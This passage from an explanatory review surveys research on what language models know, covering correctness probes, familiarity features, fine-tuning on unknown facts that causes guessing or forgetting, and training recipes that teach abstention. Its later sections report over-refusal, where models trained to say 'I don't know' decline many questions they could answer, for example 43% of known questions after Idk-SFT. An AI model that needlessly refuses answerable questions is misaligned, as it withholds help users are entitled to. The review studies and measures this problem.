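One likely cause is that probes learn shortcuts. If a model's correct answers in one dataset tend to be short, a probe can succeed there by measuring length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word was useful on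 its own.

They trained probes for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets. The AUROC was 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities. In five of the six cases, this was higher than for probes trained directly on whether the answer was right. The improvement is modest, and 0.57 is close to chance (0.5). A flexible probe could also still take a shortcut by combining the answer's length with the added word, for example by learning that "True" usually fits a short answer.

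Question difficulty is a confounder here, as it was for P(IK). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined hidden states early in a model's reasoning, before it had settled on an answer. Once the analysis controlled for difficulty, the hidden states did little to help tell right answers from wrong ones across different questions. They still helped to tell a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question, which difficulty cannot explain because it is the same for both attempts.

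### Do models have a signal of familiarity?

Training can teach a model when to abstain only if something inside the model differs between the facts it knows and the facts it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, such as a film's director, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

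The researchers examined the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which break each state down into a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others on unknown ones, across all four types. One responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also altered the chat version of the smaller model as it ran. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

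The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the signal exists before any fine-tuning, and that training a chat model to decline questions uses it.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed part of this and cast doubt on the rest. The known-entity and unknown-entity features separated known from unknown entities in new data, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature as before raised abstention from 33% to 79%. But that intervention pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes in ordinary use. When Che and Li set it near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones, but this reproduced only 12% of the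 normal difference in abstention, which could also have been chance.

The model may carry the information in a more spread-out form. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li instead copied the average difference between the hidden states for known and unknown entities. This reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention, but removing the average difference eliminated only 7%, so the model probably has other ways of reaching the same decision.

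A model can also have a clear signal and not use it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied Bielik, a family of Polish models. Even in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a probe could distinguish famous people from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. Yet the models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, and the 11-billion-parameter version hardly ever abstained. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure real ones, but also for 7 of 42 well-known ones. Both families had the signal, so the difference in behaviour presumably comes from how their developers trained them.

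Telling famous names from invented ones is easy, but recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it. Almost any model will recognise Oasis, whether or not it can say where the band first played. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Such a signal could prompt a model to abstain on unfamiliar subjects, but it would give little warning of a mistake the model has learned well.

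### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

Probes sometimes indicate knowledge that never appears in a model's answers. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge as an ability to rank answers. They took a question, a set of right and wrong answers, and a method of scoring the answers. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, was the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Because K is defined for any scoring method, researchers can use it to directly compare the knowledge shown in a model's output with that shown in its hidden states.

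One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them put the acceptable answer first in three pairs. P(True) did so in five, and a probe on the hidden states did so in all eight.

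The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. SliCK would classify many such facts as Unknown.

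Part of this gap is the difference between recognition and recall, since the researchers had to supply the missing answer before the probe could rank it. When they used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the true answer wherever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%. A model that never produces the right name should still abstain, even if it would recognise the name, unless training or a better prompt can help it recall the fact.

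Calderon and colleagues found the same gap without looking inside the models. They call a fact encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that precedes it, and known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions, two from subject to object and two in reverse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But the share that models encoded and still couldn't recall without reasoning grew to a peak of 40%.

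The strongest models tested got rare facts wrong mostly because they failed to recall facts they had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 85% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, though models generally did no worse on reverse questions when they could choose the answer from a list. Rewording a question without reversing it did not significantly change the overall results.

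### What reasoning changes

Models can recall many of these facts if they reason before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models built for reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but didn't otherwise know, and at most 20% of those it hadn't encoded. This seems odd at first, since a question like the Boardwalk one doesn't require working anything out.

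In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so they could compare the two settings without changing the weights. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model and nearly doubled it in some cases. It therefore produced correct answers that the models would hardly ever have reached without it.

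Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, while real reasoning reached about 28%. The gap between filler and real reasoning was clearer over many samples, and very long filler made results worse.

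The other part comes from recalling related facts. When the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it got the answer wrong without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got it right. The researchers extracted the related facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the improvement.

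The recalled facts can be false. When all the facts recalled in the reasoning were correct, 41% of final answers on SimpleQA Verified were right, compared with 26% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions account for much of that difference, but a smaller gap remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recalled more when explicitly prompted to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning could improve their recall further. Further training can therefore turn an unknown fact into a known one without adding the fact to the training data.

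A label of "known" applies only to a particular model, prompt format and amount of reasoning. The leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested could recall 10–20% of facts only with reasoning. A developer who labelled facts with reasoning switched off would write "I don't know" as the target for all of these, which would train a model that later runs with reasoning to withhold answers it could have given. Labels made with reasoning on would train a model that has to answer at once to guess at these facts.

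## What happens when models are fine-tuned on facts they do not know?

Schulman's account predicts that a model trained to give answers it doesn't know will learn to guess. Researchers tested this by sorting facts according to whether a given model knew them, then putting unknown facts into its training data. They found two kinds of harm. A fine-tuned model may answer questions it has no basis for answering, as Schulman predicted. It may also get questions wrong that it used to get right. Researchers call both hallucination, although they may have different causes and need different remedies.

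### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran a controlled test in 2024, using their SliCK categories. Each training set had 6,142 questions with correct answers, and the researchers varied the share that were Unknown to PaLM 2-S. The questions covered 12 relations, such as where a place is or whom someone married. The main test covered the same relations, but no person, place or other entity appeared in both training and test questions, so the model had to answer from what it knew before fine-tuning.

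The researchers considered using invented facts but decided against it. An invented fact about a real person, such as a false birthplace for Barack Obama, may contradict something the model knows. Facts about invented people leave out the most common case, in which the model has heard of someone but doesn't know a particular detail about them.

Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and by the end each model could reproduce every training answer. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when a model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Developers often stop training at this peak, a practice called early stopping.

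With early stopping, removing the unknown examples from the training set hardly changed test accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained with unknown examples did worse than models trained on the same data without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at the end.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results from all stages of training with a linear equation:

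Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (N_known / N) − 8.3 × (N_unknown / N)

Here N is the size of the training set, and N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned to reproduce so far. Learning unknown examples equal to a tenth of the training set lowers the model's expected accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning the same number of known examples raises it by about 0.7. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). Long training alone can't explain the harm, because models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and the last epoch.

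The researchers also trained models on one category of facts and tested them on all four. The table compares training on Unknown facts with training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model gets right with some prompts and wrong with others.

| Test questions | Trained on Unknown: early stopping | Trained on Unknown: 50 epochs | Trained on MaybeKnown: early stopping | Trained on MaybeKnown: 50 epochs |
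|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9% | 36.6% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered nearly half of the questions about HighlyKnown facts, the ones it had known best. Training on MaybeKnown facts, rather than HighlyKnown ones, gave the best overall accuracy, so fine-tuning can make a model more reliable on facts it only partly knows. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar benefit. When a model learned facts from a biomedical vocabulary, its answers changed from wrong to right on 22 of 379 terms left out of training (5.8%), mainly terms it already half knew.

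The harm also spread to relations absent from the training data. For example, training the model on the locations of obscure places made it worse at naming a company's founder. The drop was at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training data, and the coefficients in the equation shrank to +3.2 and −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took this as further evidence that the model had learned a general behaviour of giving answers that are not based on what it knows.

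The experiment could not test that interpretation directly, because it measured only accuracy. None of these training targets was "I don't know", and the model trained on equal shares of known and unknown facts answered every test question, even at early stopping, so its answer rate could not rise any further. The researchers also point out that a model may fail on a fact it used to know either because it has lost the fact or because it still holds the fact but no longer produces it. They counted both as hallucinations.

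### Falling back on a blind guess

To find out what a model does with questions it can't answer, researchers have to vary what the training data teaches it to do with such questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B. Their hypothesis starts from the fact that a model can fit familiar training examples by using what it knows. With an unfamiliar example, it has little to connect the question to the answer, but it can still reduce its error by learning what sort of response such questions usually get. The best single response pattern for all unfamiliar examples is

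P_unf = argmin_P Σ_i L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the target or reward function for example i, and L measures how badly the pattern P does on it. In SFT, P_unf matches how often each target occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and propose that a model defaults to it for any unfamiliar question. Gao's averaging formula is similar but lets the guess depend on the question, so a question about a band gets the name of a band.

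The researchers first used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. They fine-tuned one model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on a set where the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. On familiar test questions, both models gave the correct letter the highest probability. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities became more equal across all four letters, while the second model's shifted towards B and C, even when the answer was A or D.

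They then fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA, counting a question as unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong. They trained the first model on the true answer to every question. The second had "I don't know" as the target for the unfamiliar questions. The third had the same number of "I don't know" targets, but for randomly chosen questions.

As the questions became less familiar, the model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often. The model trained with "I don't know" assigned to random questions abstained about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. The last two models had seen the same number of "I don't know" answers, so the difference came from which questions had those answers.

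This is the clearest experimental support for the claim that human demonstrations can't easily teach a model when to abstain. Placing abstentions at random corresponds to a writer whose knowledge gaps are unrelated to the model's. As the averaging formula predicts, the model copied how often the writer abstained but got no better at abstaining on the right questions. Targets from writers whose gaps partly overlap with the model's should work better than random ones and worse than matched ones.

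Kang and colleagues also trained models with RL. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, while abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. If q is the probability of a correct answer, answering earns on average

2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3

When abstaining earns −3, answering is never worse, so the model should always guess. When abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only if q is above 0.6. For example, picking one of four letters at random is correct with probability q = 0.25 and earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The trained models roughly matched these predictions. On unfamiliar questions, they increasingly guessed when abstaining earned −3 and increasingly abstained when it earned 0.

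RL therefore doesn't prevent guessing by itself, since a reward function that penalises abstention as heavily as a mistake trains the model to guess. These runs also relied partly on SFT. Before RL, the researchers used demonstrations to train the models to abstain on 50% of the multiple-choice questions and 40% of the trivia questions. RL then only had to teach the models when to abstain, which is how Schulman proposed dividing the work between SFT and RL.

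The experiments used one fairly small model, and the hypothesis applies best to questions the model knows nothing about. Kang and colleagues say that a better explanation is still needed for the many questions that are partly familiar. They also found the same fallback pattern in reward models, which matters when a reward model has to judge facts it doesn't know.

### Do new facts damage old ones?

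The blind-guess hypothesis explains what a model does with unfamiliar questions, but not why PaLM 2-S began to fail on facts it had known well. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that learning new facts disturbs similar facts the model has already stored, an effect they call interference.

They first reproduced the earlier result in newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy reached 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed stable. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

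Kaplan and colleagues then compared interference with two other explanations. They reasoned that if the model was learning to guess, unknown facts on any subject should do similar damage. If the model was running out of storage, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts broadly. If the cause was interference, new facts should mainly damage old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

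To distinguish between these possibilities, they invented places and assigned each one a real country. Some names recombined parts of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, the countries and the training procedure were the same for both, and the models learned all the invented facts. With a million facts, training on the name-like places reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points. Training on the identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points, however many the model learned.

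The researchers also created intermediate names by replacing one or two parts of the name-like places with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's hidden states for each set of names were to its hidden states for real cities, on a scale where 1 means two hidden states point in the same direction. They then trained a model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented names | Average similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
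|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rose steadily with similarity, while the answers mattered much less. When the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented names or identifiers, the model still lost 38 to 41 points after training on a million places with name-like labels, and 4 points after training on a million places labeled with identifiers.

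Fine-tuning on unknown facts also seems to reduce accuracy on other questions, especially when their wording is similar. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning tasks about invented people and compared the effects of unknown and known facts. Unknown facts reduced accuracy by about 26% on the same task, 17–19% on tasks with similar wording and 6–7% on tasks with different wording. Whether those tasks had the same meaning as the original made little difference.

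### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model of memory. It represents each name x by a list of numbers k_x, called its key, and each possible answer y by another list, u_y. All the facts share one table of numbers, W, which is the sum of the links between names and their correct answers:

W = Σ_x u_f(x) k_xᵀ

Here f(x) is the stored answer for x. To look up a name x, the model uses W and the name's key k_x to score each possible answer y, with s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x. It then picks the answer with the highest score. For Milan, Italy should score higher than any other country.

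Fine-tuning writes new facts into the same table. Learning a new fact j, such as that Bergadena is in Greece, changes the score of answer y for an old name h by

δ = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

In this formula, η is the learning rate, u_a represents the new answer, and ū is the average of the answers, weighted by the model's current predictions for Bergadena. Angle brackets denote a measure of how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The part before the multiplication sign is how strongly the training step favours answer y, and the part after it is the overlap between the two names' keys. If the overlap is zero, the training step doesn't change the old fact.

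Suppose a model scores Italy 1 point above Greece for Milan, and training raises Greece by 2 points relative to Italy for Bergadena. If the overlap between the two names is 0.7, Greece also gains 1.4 points on Italy for Milan, and the model now answers that Milan is in Greece. If the overlap is 0.1, Greece gains only 0.2 points and the model still answers correctly.

In practice, the model learns thousands of facts, which push the scores in different directions. Some of these effects cancel out, but the random variation left over grows as facts accumulate. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of losing an old fact as

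P(forget h) ≈ g(m_h / (η √(S_h / d)))

Here m_h is the correct answer's original lead over its nearest rival, d is the length of the keys, and S_h is the sum of the squared overlaps between h and all the new names. The function g falls as the quantity in brackets rises. The risk to an old fact therefore increases if the model learns many similar names and decreases if the correct answer started well ahead. This fits the finding that Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 on HighlyKnown ones compared with before fine-tuning.

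The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that every new fact has a different answer, but the experiment reused the same countries many times. The researchers use the formula only to predict which conditions should do more damage, and some of those predictions are doubtful given the measured similarities. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give an S_h of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places could give at most 10,000, since similarity can't exceed 1. The formula would therefore predict more damage from the identifiers, but the model lost at most 4 points from them, compared with 10.3 from the name-like places. The measured similarities may include something all names share that has little effect on recall, so the overlap that matters could be much smaller. The formula gives a plausible reason why similar names interfere, but it doesn't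 yet relate the measured similarity to the amount of damage.

### Two ways to protect old facts

If interference is the cause, a developer can reduce it by limiting how far training changes the model's existing predictions. Kaplan and colleagues did this with a form of self-distillation. Unlike the teachers in the mathematics experiments, theirs had no extra information. It was a frozen copy of the model after one epoch of training on known facts. The student then trained on both known and unknown facts with the loss

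L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task trains the student to reproduce the target answers. L_distill penalises it for moving its next-token probabilities away from the teacher's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the student still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning.

Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. Final accuracy on old facts was between 80% and 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation and 78% for ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the interference account, in which the harm comes from changes in the scores of competing answers rather than from the overall size of the weight changes. In a test with the invented places, applying the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked about as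 well as applying it to all tokens, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no benefit.

The other remedy is to stop the model from learning new facts. A language model's attention layers move information between words, while its feed-forward layers store much of its factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. It could still learn the question-and-answer format. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the weight matrices in each attention layer.

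Both remedies also helped in fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose instructions and responses contain facts only incidentally. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the best any run reached. It was 1.7 points below after self-distillation and 0.9 points below after attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the two remedies differed by about two questions.

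### Are the old facts erased?

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied the same kind of damage in small models trained from scratch on synthetic biographies. Because they wrote all the training text, they knew which people each model had encountered. They trained a model on 64,000 people and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, although some of the old knowledge survived. Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the loss.

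The model's attention patterns barely changed, so the researchers suspected the feed-forward layers. They reproduced the main effects in a tiny network that had no attention and learned to match each random key to one of 30 values. This network has no way to abstain, so it can't switch from abstaining to guessing. Its failures are good evidence that learning new facts can damage memory of old ones without any learned habit of guessing.

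Learning more about people the model had already encountered did not cause the same collapse. In another experiment, a model had seen 8,000 people often and 120,000 rarely, and recalled about half the facts about the rarer group. Fine-tuning on that group raised its accuracy to nearly 70%. PaLM 2-S benefited similarly from MaybeKnown facts.

Studies differ on how quickly fine-tuning on unknown facts damages existing knowledge. PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping, even when all its fine-tuning examples were unknown. Zucchet and colleagues' models lost old knowledge almost at once, but they had only about 44 million parameters and had learned only biographies, so large language models may not forget as quickly.

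Dang and colleagues found signs that much of the lost knowledge can be recovered. They continued Qwen2.5-1.5B's pre-training on new facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about other people it had never encountered. Afterwards, its attention to the person's name was weaker when it answered questions. When known facts made up a fifth of the training data and came at the end, accuracy returned almost to the level of a model trained only on known facts. The same examples helped less when the researchers mixed them in throughout.

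Accuracy also recovered on kinds of facts that those final examples didn't cover. For instance, training on questions about people's birth years could help with questions about their universities. Brief training on known facts couldn't restore erased information it didn't contain, so the model must still have held many of these facts without being able to recall them. Kaplan and colleagues also allow for this possibility, although they usually call the effect forgetting.

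Attention changed in Dang and colleagues' models but stayed stable in Zucchet and colleagues'. Penalizing changes to the Qwen model's attention outputs reduced the damage, so attention seems to be at least part of the cause in that model.

Another result from Dang and colleagues suggests a link between guessing and lost facts. They replaced some of the known facts of one type, such as birth years, with unknown ones. The damage was much worse when they also removed the remaining known facts of that type from the training data. If the model knows none of the people in the birth-year questions, their names don't help it predict the answers, and it can do well by ignoring the names and choosing a typical year. That would be a blind guess in Kang and colleagues' sense, and learning to do it would also damage recall of birth years the model knew. This is only one possible interpretation, but learning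 to guess could cause some of the loss that other researchers attribute to interference.

### Guessing or interference?

Researchers still use the guessing account. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), for example, attributes hallucination to training that compels models to produce answers they don't know. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause of hallucinations from fine-tuning and that their results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation. But they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their test set contained no questions that the model could never answer, and Schulman's argument is mainly about those questions.

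The training data also limits what we can learn about guessing from the experiment. Every invented place had an answer, whether it had a realistic name or an identifier, and no target was "I don't know", so all the conditions trained the model to answer every time. A general habit of answering therefore can't explain why name-like places did so much more damage than identifiers. We can't tell whether the models acquired such a habit, because the test covered only familiar facts. A model could have learned to guess on every unfamiliar question without any change in its score.

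The version of the guessing account that Kaplan and colleagues tested also differs from Kang and colleagues'. The tested version predicts that all unknown facts do similar damage, whereas Kang and colleagues expect a model to guess on unfamiliar questions and keep using what it knows on familiar ones. A model might also learn to guess only about strings that look like identifiers, which would have little effect on questions about real cities.

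In one test, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set with equal shares of known and unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". At early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Relabelling cut wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers from 43% to 36%, so the model probably withheld some answers it could have given. After 50 epochs, the model answered slightly fewer questions, but its accuracy on those was still 61.8%, so the late decline no longer appeared in that measure.

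The memory model could explain part of this too. If training links thousands of obscure names to "I don't know", that response should also become more likely for similar names the language model does know. Interference could then make it decline questions it can answer, instead of making it give wrong answers.

Interference may even cause guessing. *SEAT* (2025) examines questions that a model cannot answer before or after fine-tuning. The model initially responds that it lacks the information, but after ordinary fine-tuning on a separate set of new facts, it gives confident, invented answers. The paper suggests that fine-tuning displaces the internal representations linked to abstention, so that unfamiliar questions look more like ones the model can answer. If so, training on new facts can damage a model's signal of familiarity as well as its existing knowledge.

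Models also start guessing before fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues tested their models during pre-training on people who never appeared in the data. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about these unfamiliar people. Ideal imitation, as described by the averaging formula, would have produced less confident guesses, spread over the possible birthplaces or employers according to how common each one was. All the biographies came from a source that had every detail, so pre-training had also never shown the models what to do when they lacked a fact. But the models were less confident about unfamiliar people than about those they had encountered, and later training could use this difference.

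The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Interference is the better-supported explanation for the loss of known facts, especially when new names resemble old ones. Kang and colleagues' experiments give better evidence about unfamiliar questions, where a model's behaviour depends on the targets or rewards used for such questions in training. No experiment described here varied both the similarity of the names and whether the training target was an answer or "I don't know", then measured both lost facts and unwarranted answers. Such an experiment would show how much each process contributes to the other.

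Early stopping and self-distillation protect a model's existing knowledge, but neither teaches it to abstain. When training was stopped early, the model trained on equal shares of known and unknown facts had lost little of its knowledge, but it still answered 57% of the test questions wrong because it never declined to answer. The teacher that Kaplan and colleagues used for self-distillation had also learned only from questions with answers, so training the student to stay close to it doesn't teach the student to say "I don't know". Removing the unknown facts from the training data has the same limitation, since the remaining data has no examples of how to respond to a question the model can't answer.

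## Can demonstrations be rewritten to fit one model's knowledge?

A developer can test the model before writing any demonstrations, then give each question a target that matches the result. For the Boardwalk question, the target would be "Oasis" in model A's training data and "I don't know" in model B's. The training is still ordinary SFT, with the same word-for-word loss. If this works, the obstacle is that people write demonstrations without regard to what the model knows, rather than supervised learning itself.

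Experiments by Kang et al. and Gekhman et al. suggest that demonstrations can be rewritten to fit one model's knowledge. Both groups used "I don't know" as the target answer for questions whose answers the model didn't know. Other researchers had by then turned the same idea into general methods.

### The first recipes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a base model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. A month later, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers per question from Llama 2 Chat. They tried several versions of their method, which they called honesty-oriented SFT. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also took ten samples but set a much stricter standard for counting a question as known. They called their method Idk-SFT, after "I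 don't know". The methods differ most in how they handle the questions the model failed.

| Recipe | What counted as knowing | Target for a known question | Target for a failed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, main version | The model's one answer is right | The correct answer, then "I am sure" | The correct answer, then "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning-R | The same | The correct answer | One of 16 expressions of uncertainty |
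| Yang and colleagues, Absolute | At least one of ten answers is right | One of the model's own correct answers | A fixed apology for being unable to answer |
| Yang and colleagues, Multisample | No single rule; each answer counts separately | Each correct answer, as its own example | The apology, in place of each wrong answer |
| Cheng and colleagues, Idk-SFT | All ten answers are right | One of the model's own correct answers | A fixed statement that the question is beyond its knowledge |

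*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure that Meta used in training Llama 3, called knowledge probing. Meta took passages from the pre-training text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. It then sampled the model's answers and had Llama 3 judge them against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training target. This procedure needs no human annotators, and every question is about something the model has had a chance to learn.

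Unlike the other methods, the main version of R-Tuning uses demonstrations that still contain facts the model lacks. They train the model to give an answer it doesn't know and then to admit doubt. In use, the model answers first and then responds to a follow-up prompt about whether it is sure. Zhang, Diao and colleagues preferred this to replacing the answer because it uses all the correct answers in the dataset. Training on unknown facts can damage the model's knowledge of other facts, but they trained for only one epoch, and Gekhman and colleagues found little damage that early.

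The choice of threshold can undo much of the benefit of testing. The rule in Idk-SFT counts a fact as known only if all ten samples are right. Model A names Oasis nine times in ten, so the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the rule would probably label the fact unknown and train A to withhold it. The Absolute rule requires only one right answer. Model B names Oasis once in ten, so it has a 65% chance of giving at least one right answer in ten samples, and the rule would probably train B to answer.

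Multisample avoids this problem. A's training data would contain about nine examples of "Oasis" and one apology, while B's would contain one "Oasis" and nine apologies. If the models learned these proportions, A would answer and B would abstain under greedy decoding, which Yang and colleagues used in their tests. The effective cut-off is somewhere near 50%, without anyone having to set it.

### Do matched targets work better?

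One of the baselines in *Alignment for Honesty* comes close to isolating the effect of the targets. It used the same 8,000 trivia questions and the same loss as the Absolute version, but the target for each failed question was the true answer instead of the apology. The model could hardly have known the answers to about a quarter of the questions. The researchers then tested both versions on 1,000 questions that the original model had answered perfectly. Accuracy fell to 87.7% after training on the true answers and to 95.9% after training on the apologies. The measure counts a response as right if it includes the correct answer, even alongside an expression of doubt. Schulman's account and the interference account would both predict the larger drop after training on the true answers.

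The trained models also learned to abstain, but they sometimes declined questions that the original model had answered correctly. Of the new trivia questions that the 13-billion-parameter model couldn't answer correctly before or after training, the Absolute version declined 48% and the Multisample version 68%. Of those that the original model had answered correctly, Absolute declined 10% and Multisample 16%. Multisample's rate of declining such questions rose to 24% on a different set, taken from Google searches.

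Idk-SFT caused more over-refusal. Its strict standard classed 45% of the 11,313 test questions as known to Llama 2 7B Chat. After training, the model answered 28.6% of all questions correctly and only 6.0% incorrectly, but it declined 43% of the known questions. The real rate of needless refusal may be higher because the test used the same standard as the training, so declining a question the model would have answered correctly nine times in ten counted as a success.

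Cheng and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on labels that fitted Mistral 7B or Baichuan2 7B, two models of similar size. It then declined 61% of the questions it knew with Mistral's labels and 81% with Baichuan2's, compared with 43% with its own. The other two models' datasets contained more "I don't know" targets, which would make any model more reluctant to answer and could also explain the increase. But when Kang and colleagues held the number of those targets constant in their test with random labels, it still mattered which questions had them, so the mismatch between labels and model probably explains at least some of the difference.

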